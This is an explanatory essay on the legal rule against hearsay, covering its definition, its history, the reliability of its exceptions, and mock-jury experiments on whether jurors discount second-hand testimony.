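# Excluding untested hearsay, and whether jurors overvalue it

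## What is hearsay, and how did courts come to exclude it?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as evidence that what was said is true. Courts in common-law countries (England and the places that took their legal system from it) generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions. The usual objection is that nobody can question the person who made the statement. Many lawyers also predict that jurors would believe such statements more readily than they should. Psychologists have been testing that prediction on mock jurors since about 1990.

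Suppose a customer stands trial for stealing a watch from a shop. The store manager, who was in the back office at the time, testifies that his cashier told him an hour later, "I saw that man put the watch in his pocket." Lawyers call the cashier the declarant, because he made the statement, and the manager the hearsay witness, because he reports it. The defence lawyer can cross-examine the manager, questioning him to expose error or dishonesty, but the manager can answer only for what he heard. Only the cashier could answer questions about where he was standing, how sure he was and whether he took the watch himself, and he is not in court.

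### The definition

Rule 801(c) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), which govern US federal trials, defines hearsay as a statement that "the declarant does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing" and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted" in it. A statement can be spoken or written, or it can be conduct, such as a nod, if the person meant it as an assertion. Only a person can make a statement, so a police dog's bark falls outside the rule, and so does a machine's output, as Sevier (2023) points out in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*.

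The first condition also covers a witness's own earlier statements. If the cashier testifies, "I told my manager that day that I saw him take it," his remark to the manager is still an out-of-court statement, even though he is now in front of the jury.

The second condition, which concerns the purpose for which a statement is offered, causes most of the difficulty. At the theft trial, the prosecutor offers the cashier's words to prove that the customer pocketed the watch. The words help only if they are true, so they are hearsay. The same words would not be hearsay if the customer were acquitted and then sued the store for locking him in the back office until the police came, and the store offered them to show that the manager had good reason to hold him. The manager would repeat the cashier's words to show what he had been told when he acted, and they would serve that purpose equally well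 if the cashier had lied. The manager's hearing and honesty would matter instead of the cashier's, and the manager is available for questioning.

It is not always clear whether a statement is hearsay. Sevier (2015), in *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, describes a dispute over a will in which the heir claims that the dead man was not of sound mind when he wrote it. The person who stands to inherit under the will offers letters that acquaintances sent to the dead man at the time, which imply that he was competent. Sevier does not consider the letters hearsay, because they are not offered to prove what they assert. An English court decided the other way on similar facts in *Wright v. Tatham* (1837). The English result has some merit, because such letters are good evidence of the man's competence only if the writers judged him correctly, and the writers are not in court to be questioned.

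### How the US rules are arranged

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute, the rules themselves or other Supreme Court rules provide otherwise. Most of the article on hearsay describes out-of-court statements that the ban does not cover.

Rule 801(d) labels some statements "not hearsay" even though they meet both conditions of 801(c). The most important are an opposing party's own statements. If the customer told a friend "I took it", the prosecutor may use that against him. The rule also covers what a party's employee said, while employed, about a matter within the scope of the job. So if watching for thieves was part of the cashier's job, and he had admitted to the manager that he pointed out the wrong man, the customer could use that admission in his lawsuit against the store. The drafters explained, in a passage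 Sevier quotes, that admitting such statements follows from the adversary system. They did not claim that the statements are especially reliable.

Rule 801(d) also covers certain earlier statements by a witness who is now testifying and open to cross-examination. Under the wording in force since 1975, an earlier statement that contradicts the witness's testimony counts as proof of what it says only if the witness made it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or other proceeding. Lawyers can use other contradictory statements to attack the witness's credibility, but the judge has to tell the jury to consider them only for that purpose. An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sent to Congress on 8 April will remove the perjury condition on 1 December 2026 unless Congress intervenes. The committee note that U.S. Courts published with the proposal calls the dangers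 of hearsay "largely nonexistent" when the declarant is in court and the jury can watch him explain or deny the inconsistency.

The exceptions proper number twenty-eight. Twenty-three of them, in Rule 803, apply whether or not the declarant could come to court. The theory behind them is that some circumstances make a statement trustworthy enough to do without him. If the cashier had shouted "He's got the watch!" as the customer's hand closed on it, the manager could repeat the shout, because Rule 803 admits a description of an event that the speaker gives during it or immediately afterwards. His calmer account an hour later gets no such help. Rule 803 likewise admits:

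- what people say under the stress of a startling event;
- what patients say to obtain medical treatment;
- records that a business routinely makes at or near the time of an event, from someone with knowledge of it;
- authenticated documents from before 1998, and family records down to the engraving on an urn.

Rule 804 contains the other five exceptions, which apply only when the declarant is unavailable. A declarant counts as unavailable if he is dead or seriously ill, claims a privilege, refuses to testify, cannot remember, or is absent and the party offering the statement could not reasonably bring him to court. The court may then admit his earlier testimony if the party it is now offered against (or, in a civil case, that party's predecessor in interest) had a chance and a similar motive to question him then. It may admit what a person who believed he was dying said about the cause,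 though in criminal cases only if the charge is homicide. It may also admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it, and some statements about family history. A party who deliberately and wrongfully keeps a witness away cannot use the hearsay ban to exclude what the witness said. The drafters made a more modest argument for these exceptions than for those in Rule 803. They accepted that such hearsay is not equal to live testimony, but preferred it to losing the evidence completely.

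Rule 807, the residual exception, covers statements that fit none of these categories. The judge must find that the statement has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, considering any corroboration, and that it proves its point better than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. The party must also give the other side notice so that it can prepare an answer.

Under Rule 805, hearsay within hearsay is admissible only if each statement has its own exception. For example, a hospital chart might record that a patient said her neck hurt after a car hit her from behind. The chart and the patient's remark are separate out-of-court statements. The chart can qualify as a routine record, and the remark as a statement made for treatment. If the chart also records her saying that the other driver had been drinking, that remark doesn't fall under the treatment exception because it has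 no bearing on her medical care.

If a court admits hearsay over a party's objection, Rule 806 still lets that party attack the absent declarant's credibility with any evidence the party could have used had the declarant testified, such as a contradictory remark.

### How the rule arose

Medieval England had no rule against hearsay because it had no rules of evidence. Sevier describes jurors going out into their communities to find out what had happened. Forbidding them second-hand reports would have made little sense, since they gathered much of their knowledge that way. According to Koch (2018), in *The Hearsay Rule's True Raison d'Etre*, the surviving published material suggests that before 1550 juries still relied to an important extent on what they had learned outside the courtroom.

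Lawyers arguing against hearsay most often cite the 1603 trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, whom the Crown accused of plotting to overthrow James I and put the king's cousin, Arbella Stuart, on the throne. In Sevier's account, the main evidence was a confession by Lord Cobham, an alleged fellow plotter, that implicated Raleigh. Raleigh believed that Cobham, who was imprisoned nearby, had since retracted it. He asked the Crown to produce Cobham and offered to accept conviction if Cobham repeated the accusation in person. The Crown refused, saying that doing so would dangerously weaken the king's protection, that other circumstances already confirmed the confession, and that Cobham might retract it out of favour or fear and so mislead the jury. The last reason is nearly the reverse of the modern argument, because the prosecutors thought the untested document was less likely to mislead jurors than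 the live witness.

The Crown's only live witness was Dyer, a boat pilot, who testified that a Portuguese man in Lisbon had told him that Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat. Raleigh objected, without success. The jury convicted him in less than fifteen minutes, and the Crown had him beheaded in 1618. Many in England came to regard the verdict as a disgrace, and legal scholars believe that the Americans who wrote a right to confront one's accusers into the Sixth Amendment had the trial in mind.

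Courts did not start excluding hearsay at once. On the standard account, the change came as jurors stopped investigating cases themselves and came to know only what they heard in court, and judges began to control what they were allowed to hear. Lawyers also began routinely examining witnesses aloud, which made a statement that nobody could examine look defective by comparison.

Historians disagree about when excluding hearsay became a firm rule. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar whose treatise dominated the subject in the twentieth century, wrote in 1904 that the common-law courts had established the rule in essentially its modern form between about 1675 and 1696. The legal historian John Langbein disputed this in 1996. According to Sevier's account of his view, courts in that period seem to have admitted hearsay "aplenty", even though jurists understood that something was wrong with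 it. Langbein worked from the shorthand notes that Sir Dudley Ryder took of trials he presided over from 1754 to 1756, when he was Chief Justice of the King's Bench.

Part of this dispute is probably about what counts as a rule. Published reports and treatises preserve the rulings that lawyers thought worth citing, while a judge's private notes show what evidence he admitted day to day. Koch, who works mainly from reports, statutes and treatises, makes little use of Ryder's notes because they bear more on trial practice. Judges may have stated the principle by 1700 and applied it loosely for decades afterwards. Sevier's description of early enforcement as inconsistent and incomplete is consistent with this.

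In the United States, the rule against hearsay may have hardened even later. According to the abstract of an article by Stanford law professor David Sklansky, in Legal History Blog's *Sklansky on Slavery and the Hearsay Rule* (2022), the Supreme Court's 1813 decision in *Queen v. Hepburn* did more than any other case to turn a flexible preference for live testimony into a rigid rule of exclusion. The decision kept a woman and her daughter enslaved by excluding evidence that one of their ancestors had been free.

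### From weak evidence to fallible jurors

Wigmore also thought that the rule arose because judges feared jurors would overvalue statements that no cross-examination had tested, while trained judges could be trusted to weigh them. Koch thinks this history is wrong. He argues that the modern rule combines seven older ones, including a rule about affidavits, a rule requiring testimony by word of mouth, and separate rules for unsworn oral and unsworn written hearsay. Two of the seven seem to have appeared first in the courts of equity, where judges decided the facts without a jury. Wigmore thought that equity courts had copied their hearsay rules from the common law, but that cannot explain rules that equity had first. According to Koch's evidence, early judges considered some kinds of hearsay too unreliable for anyone to base a decision on. They also thought that anyone who had to weigh testimony,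 judge or juror, needed to see the witness and hear him questioned.

Sevier traces a similar shift in the reasons courts and scholars have given for excluding hearsay. Early in the nineteenth century, the common view was that hearsay was too weak to support a verdict, because the declarant had usually sworn no oath and faced no questions. The modern view is that jurors will give it more weight than it deserves. The two views overlapped for a while. As early as 1811, in a dispute over the Berkeley peerage, Chief Justice Mansfield remarked that "no man can tell what effect" hearsay might have on jurors' minds. Only the modern view makes the case for exclusion depend on how jurors actually behave, since hearsay that is simply too weak is as useless to a judge as to a jury.

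Defenders of the modern claim also have to explain why hearsay needs a ban when other doubtful evidence does not. Jurors routinely hear biased character witnesses, eyewitnesses who may be mistaken and experts who contradict each other, and courts trust jurors to weigh that testimony. Treating hearsay differently on grounds of accuracy assumes that jurors are worse at discounting an absent speaker than at discounting a dubious one who is present. In its 1972 notes, the committee that drafted the federal rules compared three ways of handling hearsay but, as Sevier observes, discussed no empirical research on this assumption. The most directly relevant experiments came almost two decades later.

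## Why exclude a statement because nobody cross-examined its source?

The modern case against hearsay starts from four ways any statement can mislead. The speaker may have misperceived the event, may misremember it, may be lying, or may have used words that the listener misunderstands. Lawyers call these the testimonial infirmities. Sevier finds them in the common law and in an influential article by Edmund Morgan, *Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept* (1948). Live witnesses are prone to all four as well, but with hearsay nobody can question the person who made the original statement.

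### The testimonial triangle

In *Triangulating Hearsay*, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe (1974) represented reliance on hearsay as a triangle. Its corners are what the declarant said or did (A), what he believed (B), and the fact to be proved (C). A juror who relies on hearsay has to infer B from A and then C from B, which Tribe describes as a trip into the declarant's head and out again.

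The cashier in the theft trial had told his manager, "I saw that man put the watch in his pocket." Before this remark (A) can help prove the theft, a juror has to work out what the cashier believed, and the juror could get that wrong if the remark was ambiguous or insincere. The cashier may have meant a different man from the one the manager had in mind, or seen the customer put away his own watch. He may also have lied, for instance because he took the watch himself and wanted somebody to blame.

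Even if the manager understood the cashier correctly and the cashier meant what he said, the juror still has to infer what happened at the counter from what the cashier believed. The cashier's perception may have been faulty, if he was across a crowded shop when he saw a hand move towards a pocket and assumed that it held the watch. His memory may also have been faulty, if he served twenty people in the following hour and attributed the act to the wrong person.

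The manager's testimony has its own triangle, in which A is what the manager says in court, B is what he believes the cashier told him, and C is what the cashier actually said. The manager may have misheard, forgotten the exact words, be lying or express himself badly. Jurors therefore face eight possible failures instead of four. If each step had a 95 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others, four steps would all be sound about 81 percent of the time and eight about 66 percent. The 95 percent figure is invented, and the steps are unlikely to be equally risky, since hearing one sentence in a quiet office is easier than following a stranger's hands across a shop. The defence lawyer can also question the manager about his four steps, so the usual objection to hearsay concerns the cashier's four.

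Tribe's own example involves conduct. In 1971, when the US government was about to conduct a nuclear test at Amchitka in Alaska, James Schlesinger, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. Tribe imagines a lawsuit over the government's safety precautions in which someone offers the trip as evidence that the blast was reasonably safe. The trip proves nothing about safety unless Schlesinger believed the test was safe and was right about it, even though it looks like circumstantial evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word. He apparently wanted to calm public fears, so he might have gone without believing the test was safe. He might also have misread or forgotten some of the data.

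The triangle applies to more evidence than the US rule does. In *On Hearsay* (2016), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gives the example of someone opening an umbrella. He explains that this communicates that it is raining, but the hearsay rule does not apply because the person has made no statement. Yet anyone who infers rain from the umbrella is relying on its owner's belief about the weather, which could be wrong.

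Tribe sees no hearsay problem when a juror can go straight from A to C. If the question were whether the cashier could still speak after a blow to the head, his remark would show that he could, whatever he believed about the watch.

In a footnote, Tribe considers the objection that jurors don't need to think about beliefs, because they could treat the remark like a gauge reading and ask how often a theft has really occurred when a shop worker reports one. He answers that jurors will probably reason about the speaker's state of mind even if they don't strictly need to. He adds that the frequency may itself depend on the speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie, so information about these could still change the estimate.

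### What the oath, the witness's presence and the questions add

Witnesses at a common-law trial ordinarily testify under oath, in person before whoever decides the facts, and subject to cross-examination. The drafters of the federal rules listed these three conditions in a 1972 note that Sevier quotes.

The oath discourages lying by reminding the witness of a duty to tell the truth and exposing him to punishment for perjury. It does very little to prevent honest mistakes, such as a cashier picking out the wrong man.

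When a witness testifies in person, jurors can watch his demeanour. They may notice that he hesitates or sounds less certain than his words suggest. The manager can testify that the cashier "seemed sure", but then the jurors have to rely on the manager's impression.

Cross-examination can address all four infirmities. Strahorn argues in *The Hearsay Rule and Admissions* that it works partly in advance, because a witness who fears contradicting himself has a reason to be truthful. The questions also bring out details that the witness omitted and expose defects in how he perceived, remembered or described the event. A lawyer could ask the cashier how far away he was standing, what the customer was wearing, how many people he served before he spoke to the manager, and whether stock had gone missing on his earlier shifts. If the cashier had been a metre away with a clear view, his answers would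 strengthen the prosecution's case. So a jury that hears only the manager may miss reasons to believe the cashier as well as reasons to doubt him.

Posner thinks that lawyers and trial judges overrate cross-examination as a way of finding the truth, and that the adversary system relies on it too heavily. He wants judges to appoint more neutral experts and let jurors ask questions. He speaks from experience, having regularly conducted trials while he was an appeals judge, but he gives no figures for how often cross-examination exposes an error or unsettles an honest witness.

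### The argument from accuracy

Worries about absent speakers do not by themselves justify a ban. To get from the infirmities to exclusion, someone who cares about accurate verdicts needs four premises:

1. Statements that nobody has cross-examined are less reliable than testimony that someone has. (Empirical.)
2. Jurors cannot tell how much less reliable they are. (Empirical.)
3. Jurors will therefore give them too much weight. (Empirical, although it is worded as a deduction.)
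4. Excluding them produces more accurate verdicts than admitting them and letting the lawyers argue about their weight. (Empirical, once someone has decided how to count wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals.)

Untested statements are plausibly less reliable on average, but their reliability varies widely. Posner observes that almost everything we know is hearsay, in the sense that we learned it from teachers, colleagues, books or electronic media, and that some of it is reliable and much of it is not. An untested statement can also have the advantage of being made earlier than testimony. The cashier spoke to his manager an hour after the theft, while a trial might take place a year later. His testimony would gain from the questioning and lose from the extra year of forgetting, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Testing a remark is usually better than leaving it untested,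 but courts often have to choose between an untested remark and nothing, or between an early remark and late testimony.

The main objection to the claim that jurors cannot judge the difference is that courts already trust them to weigh biased witnesses, unreliable eyewitnesses and competing experts. Sevier cites *Wipf v. Kowalski* (2008), a medical negligence case in which a federal appeals court said that weighing the competing experts was up to whoever decides the facts at trial, not the reviewing court. It is hard to see why jurors who are trusted to choose between two specialists without medical training could not also allow for the fact that a cashier was not in court to be cross-examined.

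Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that the biased witness and the two experts answer questions in front of the jury, which may expose their weaknesses. If the cashier has a grudge against the customer, jurors may never learn of it. But they can still realise that he might have one. They know he is absent, the defence lawyer can remind them, and Rule 806 lets her attack his credibility with other evidence. The reply is therefore strongest if jurors tend to overlook dangers that nobody has demonstrated to them. Whether they do is a psychological question, and the trust placed in jurors elsewhere doesn't settle it.

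If jurors are bad at estimating the reliability of hearsay, they might undervalue it rather than overvalue it. They might treat "he told me that she said" as gossip and ignore a statement that deserved belief. To predict that jurors will overvalue hearsay, a defender of the rule needs evidence about the direction of their mistakes. Posner mentions studies in which jurors were sceptical of hearsay, and infers that, if those studies are right, admitting even unreliable hearsay does little harm.

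The last premise compares excluding the cashier's remark with admitting it. Exclusion deprives jurors of whatever information the remark contained, so it improves accuracy only if the mistakes they would have made with the remark are worse than the mistakes they make without it. That depends on how far they misjudge the remark and how informative it was. Exclusion may also help by pushing the prosecutor to bring the cashier to court, but it can't do that when the cashier is dead or untraceable. Posner would keep a hearsay rule mainly because he expects that, without one, lawyers would offer far more hearsay and judges would spend their time estimating how reliable each statement is, which is often very difficult. This argument concerns the length and cost of trials, and it could be right even if jurors weighed hearsay perfectly.

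### Do the exceptions select reliable statements?

If the circumstances that qualify a statement for an exception make it more trustworthy, judges can admit the more reliable hearsay and exclude the rest. A direct test would compare how often statements within an exception and excluded statements are false, and researchers would need an independent way of knowing the truth in each case.

The committee that advises on the federal evidence rules came close to commissioning such research. After a symposium in October 2015, one of its members suggested that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, run experiments on present sense impressions and excited utterances. The Center offered a survey of existing work as a first step. Timothy Lau (2016), in *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions*, found no study that directly tested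 the assumptions behind either exception. He relied instead on research about lying, attention and emotion that psychologists had done for other purposes.

The hearsay exception for present sense impressions rests on the theory that someone who describes an event as it happens, or immediately afterwards, has had no time to invent a lie or to forget. Posner rejects the part about lying. He cites research indicating that people can make up a lie in less than a second, and gives the example of a man who, asked in the street whether an acquaintance's hideous new dog is beautiful, says yes at once. He also complains that courts have stretched "immediately" to cover gaps of ten, sixteen and even twenty-three minutes. He notes that Wigmore was already calling the exception arbitrary in 1904.

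Posner also claims that most lies are spontaneous. He cites a 2012 study by Monica Whitty and colleagues, which examined deception across different modes of communication and found that planned lies were rarer than spontaneous ones. Sevier cites the same study against the exception, but warns that research on the exceptions is scarce and underdeveloped. He adds that Allen (2016), in *The Hearsay Rule as a Rule of Admission Revisited*, questioned whether the study helps evaluate this exception.

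That caution is statistically sound, because the study concerns the share of lies that are spontaneous, while a court needs to know the share of spontaneous statements that are lies. Suppose a woman makes 1,000 spontaneous remarks, of which 20 are lies, and 50 planned ones, of which 10 are lies. Two-thirds of her lies are spontaneous, but only 2 percent of her spontaneous remarks are lies, compared with 20 percent of her planned ones. A rule that favoured spontaneous remarks would therefore help a court.

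Lau's review gives a more useful account of when a quick lie is likely. He divides the process into three stages:

- The speaker needs an opportunity, which means an event that he could plausibly lie about to his own advantage and a listener who cannot contradict him.
- He has to decide to lie. Lau reports that people with no motive to lie tend to tell the truth by default, while some researchers think that people who stand to gain tend to lie by default. Overriding either default takes time and effort.
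- He has to construct a lie good enough to survive investigation by a lawyer, who may not offer evidence that she knows to be false. Constructing a lie generally takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and time pressure makes it harder.

Time pressure makes a convincing story harder to produce, but it may also leave a speaker who sees an advantage in lying too little time to reconsider. Lau says existing research has largely not addressed whether people who make such statements in real cases have a motive to lie or could notice one quickly enough.

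Christopher Sundby has since tested the timing in two experiments, published in 2025, that used behavioural tasks and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The results of the first suggest that people lie differently about present events than about past ones. After a delay, participants used a strategy that put less strain on working memory and gave fewer outward signs of lying, though it may have weakened their memory of the event. In the second, participants lied significantly more often and made significantly fewer errors when they had as little as three seconds to prepare than when they had to respond to a prompt within half a second. Sundby also surveyed research on memory and concluded that these statements probably contain fewer memory errors. He thinks the exception has a legitimate psychological basis but should cover only descriptions given during the event.

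This supports a much narrower exception than the one courts apply. The cashier's shout of "He's got the watch!" as the customer's hand closed on it might qualify. A description ten minutes later would have lost most of the protection against lying. Even the shout gives jurors only part of that protection, because the manager who heard it could notice the outward signs of a quick lie, while the jurors have only his report. If the cashier had sent a text message, nobody would have seen or heard any such signs.

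The hearsay exception for excited utterances rests on its drafters' theory that the excitement of a startling event can suspend a person's capacity to reflect, and so prevent deliberate lies. Both the time since the event and what the speaker did in the meantime matter. Under New York law, the decisive question is whether the circumstances justify concluding that the speaker was not moved by "studied reflection", according to New York State Courts' *Excited Utterance*.

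Excitement might, however, make people more honest but less accurate. On the triangle, it would make the step from words to belief more reliable and the step from belief to event less reliable. Posner makes this objection, noting that the drafters claimed only that excitement *may* prevent *conscious* fabrication, which leaves open whether an honest speaker misperceived what happened.

Evidence on both effects is thin. Lau quotes John Myers and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that, to their knowledge, psychologists had never directly tested whether stress inhibits the ability to lie. Sevier cites conflicting studies on accuracy. Tim Valentine and Jan Mesout, who studied eyewitness identification in the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, found in 2009 that high arousal impaired visitors' ability to take in and later recall what they saw. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues found in 2016 that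 stress had no robust harmful effect on identification. Neither study shows how people behave after the violence that often prompts these statements. Researchers cannot ethically put volunteers through anything close to domestic abuse, and Lau warns that results from safe, artificial situations may not apply to real ones.

Lau is nonetheless more favourable to both exceptions than Posner or Sevier. Looking back on his reviews two years later in *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence*, Lau (2018) judged that research generally supported the drafters' reasons, though not conclusively. The disagreement is partly about what the exceptions have to achieve. People can lie within a second, so immediacy does not guarantee honesty, but immediate statements may still contain fewer lies than considered ones. An exception meant to pick out the better hearsay needs only that to be true.

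The exception for dying declarations, which are statements by people who believe they are about to die, was first justified on religious grounds. In *Rex v. Woodcock* (1789), an English court reasoned that a dying woman expected to answer to God soon, and that this bound her to the truth as strongly as an oath would. The American drafters accepted that this reasoning had lost its force for some people, but thought that dying people still felt "powerful psychological pressures" to tell the truth. Few evidence scholars find even the modern version convincing. The law professor Aviva Orenstein, quoted by Lau, calls the exception "the laughing stock of hearsay exceptions", though she defends it on other grounds.

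Critics point out that a dying person may have other reasons for speaking, such as self-justification or a wish to blame an enemy, and may be in no condition to observe or remember well. Sevier refers to research on how a shortage of oxygen affects thinking, and to a Brazilian study in which healthcare workers often reported that dying patients had visions of dead relatives. A court can learn little from that study about someone who names her attacker minutes after a shooting. Lau found no direct test of whether dying people lie less, and an ethical one is hard to imagine, since researchers cannot bring volunteers close to death.

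The cases Lau collected also show how much these statements vary. In *United States v. Jordan*, a stabbed inmate begged doctors to save him, repeatedly asked whether he was going to die, and named his attacker more than once before he died about seven hours after the attack. In *Bray v. Ingersoll-Rand*, a man dying of asbestos-related disease signed a brief affidavit about his working conditions two days before his death, and the court thought it likely to be admissible. In *Pittman v. County of Madison*, the court admitted a letter that a prisoner had written a couple of hours before he tried to kill himself. The stabbed man may have been in shock and short of time to invent anything, while the man who signed the affidavit had time to prepare a statement about the very facts at issue in a lawsuit. Even if approaching death makes people more honest, it seems unlikely to have the same effect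 on all three. Such statements seldom reach federal trial courts. Lau found only six district judges who mentioned admitting one in 2014 and 2015.

The usual argument for admitting statements to doctors is that patients want the right treatment and know that a false answer could get them the wrong one. Sevier challenges this with a 2015 survey by Zocdoc, a medical appointment booking company, in which people admitted lying to their doctors. Among millennials, 22 percent said they would rather confide in a trusted beauty or fitness professional than a doctor, compared with 12 percent of older people. The company called this "45 percent more likely", although 22 is about 83 percent more than 12.

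Sevier also mentions a trial in Black barbershops, where customers' blood pressure fell further when barbers worked with specially trained pharmacists than when barbers only urged customers to see a doctor. The researchers were testing a treatment and did not measure honesty. The survey is more relevant, but it does not show how often a recorded symptom is false. A patient who conceals how much she drinks may still be truthful about the neck pain that matters in a lawsuit over a car accident. A more serious worry is that the exception covers diagnosis as well as treatment, so it can extend to a patient who sees a doctor with a lawsuit already in mind. That patient may have as much reason to exaggerate the pain as to describe it accurately.

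## Do mock jurors give hearsay less weight than live testimony?

If jurors made no allowance for a declarant's absence, the store manager's report of what his cashier saw would persuade them as much as the cashier's own testimony. Researchers can test this by giving groups of mock jurors, people who judge a simulated trial, the same case with live testimony, with hearsay, or without the statement. Comparing the hearsay and live testimony groups shows whether jurors discount hearsay, and comparing the hearsay group with the group that never heard the statement shows whether hearsay influences them at all. Neither comparison settles whether jurors overvalue hearsay, because they could discount it and still believe it more than they should.

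### Does hearsay change verdicts?

In 1991, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos published one of the earliest experiments. Their mock jurors read a trial transcript that contained both hearsay and other evidence. The researchers varied the strength of each separately across several versions of the transcript. According to Sevier, they made the hearsay stronger or weaker by changing how confident the hearsay witness was and how well the declarant had been able to see the crime.

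*Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) summarises a study by Landsman and Rakos. Jurors said that strong or moderate hearsay mattered more to their decisions than weak hearsay or innocuous statements. Yet jurors who read strong hearsay against the defendant were no more likely to convict him than jurors who read no hearsay. Landsman and Rakos suggested that jurors might be sceptical of hearsay and therefore reluctant to act on it.

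That is a plausible reading, but the experiment does not establish it. The experiment found no difference in verdicts, but it may have missed a modest one. The ratings of importance record what jurors thought had influenced them, which may differ from what actually did. Kovera and colleagues also point out that Landsman and Rakos did not test whether jurors rated the hearsay differently from the other evidence. The results therefore do not measure whether jurors gave hearsay less weight than live testimony.

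In *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence*, Miene, Park and Borgida (1992) showed mock jurors a simulated trial on videotape. Some jurors saw only circumstantial evidence. Others also saw a hearsay witness, an eyewitness or both, and the two witnesses gave virtually identical facts. According to Kovera and colleagues' summary, jurors convicted less often after hearing the hearsay witness than after hearing the eyewitness, and they rated the eyewitness as more reliable and more influential.

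The hearsay seems to have had little effect of its own. Jurors who heard hearsay and circumstantial evidence did not convict at a significantly different rate from jurors who heard circumstantial evidence alone. When the researchers asked jurors to name the most important evidence, few mentioned the hearsay witness. In the watch case, jurors who heard the manager repeat the cashier's accusation would not convict detectably more often than jurors who knew only that the customer had been standing near the watches.

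The researchers concluded that jurors do not rely heavily on hearsay and appeared to undervalue it. The claim that they undervalued it is reasonable if the hearsay should have changed some minds. The same facts led to more convictions when they came from an eyewitness, so they were probably worth something second-hand. Adding the hearsay witness to the eyewitness did not significantly change convictions either, but that is less surprising, since jurors had already heard virtually the same facts from someone better placed to know them.

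Kovera and colleagues ran an experiment of their own and likewise found that mock jurors were more sceptical of hearsay witnesses than of eyewitnesses.

Much of the later research concerns children, because prosecutors in sexual abuse cases often have to choose between calling the child and calling an adult the child told. Sevier reviews several of these studies. In one, a 1999 study by David Ross and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to convict when the child testified than when the child's mother reported what the child had said. They also rated the child's account as more candid and honest when it came directly from the child. Jonathan Golding and colleagues found a difference in the same direction that year, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 times in 100).

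These results may partly reflect sympathy. Gail Goodman and colleagues reported in 2006 that jurors who saw a child testify live found the child more credible and also felt more empathy for the child. A juror who convicts because a frightened child is sitting in front of her has given the live testimony more weight without necessarily noticing anything wrong with the mother's report. The experiments with adult witnesses are therefore easier to interpret.

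### What happens when the statement passes through more people?

Rule 805 requires a separate exception for each layer of hearsay. If jurors understand the reason for this rule, they should trust a statement less each time another person relays it. In 2015 Sevier tested this on 149 paid online participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They read about a robbery in which a man in a blue ski cap jumped behind the counter of a convenience store while the clerk was away and took about $300. A police officer arrested the defendant, who was wearing a blue ski cap and carrying $400, two blocks from the store.

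A stock boy restocking the shelves a few feet away had seen the robber. Participants learned what he saw in one of four ways:

- the stock boy testified himself (no hearsay);
- the store manager testified to what the stock boy had told him (single hearsay);
- the store's owner testified to what the manager had passed on (double hearsay);
- the co-owner testified to what the owner had heard from the manager (triple hearsay).

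Nobody cross-examined this witness in any of the four versions, because Sevier wanted to know whether jurors would discount hearsay without a lawyer's questions alerting them to its weaknesses. The stock boy's live testimony was therefore untested, so participants who gave it more weight were responding to hearing him speak for himself, not to seeing him stand up to questioning.

The mock jurors rated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), and gave a verdict. The table shows their results and those of a replication that Sevier published in 2023. The conviction percentages are approximate and were calculated from the coefficients of his published regression.

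| | Live witness | Single hearsay | Double hearsay | Triple hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of guilt, 2015 (1 to 7) | 5.48 | 4.31 | 3.21 | 2.51 |
| Share voting to convict, 2015 | 71% | 57% | 45% | 21% |
| Strength of the evidence, 2023 (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 3.23 | 2.88 | 2.15 |

In the 2015 study, each extra person in the chain lowered the average guilt rating by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The drop from live testimony to single hearsay was about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect by convention in psychology. The drop from single to double hearsay was also statistically significant, but the drop from double to triple was not quite significant (p = 0.079).

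Verdicts followed the same order. Participants who read live testimony convicted about three and a half times as often as those who read triple hearsay. Sevier writes that they were over nine and a half times more likely to convict, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Most hearsay disputes involve a single layer, for which the verdicts are less conclusive. About 71 percent of participants convicted on live testimony and 57 percent on single hearsay. Judging by the published standard errors, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 times in 100 even if the form of the testimony made no difference. The experiment gives strong evidence that single hearsay makes a defendant seem less likely to be guilty than live testimony does, but only weak evidence that it reduces convictions. The videotaped trial provides better evidence on convictions.

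### Does the result replicate?

Many of the classic hearsay studies were nearly thirty years old by 2023, and Sevier thought anyone proposing to overhaul the rule should first check whether the studies' findings still held. He recruited 200 people for one of his replications through Connect, another online research platform, and analysed the answers of the 156 who passed his comprehension and attention checks. The story was almost the same as in 2015, with a store employee as the eyewitness, the same kinds of hearsay witness, and the arrest of a man with a blue ski cap and $400. This time the officer also produced blurry surveillance footage of the theft.

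Ratings of the evidence again fell with each layer of hearsay, from 4.09 for the live witness to 2.15 for triple hearsay. Sevier found a significant downward trend across the four versions. The three hearsay groups combined averaged 2.78, also significantly lower than the rating for live testimony. He did not report a test of single hearsay against live testimony.

Guilt ratings fell much less, from 5.42 with the live witness to 4.85 with the hearsay groups combined. Whether participants heard hearsay or live testimony accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in their ratings of how strong the evidence was, but only about 4 percent of the variation in their ratings of guilt. The smaller effect on guilt makes sense because a judgement about guilt takes in the whole case, and a participant who ignored the eyewitness account completely still had the cap, the cash, the nearby arrest and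 the footage to consider.

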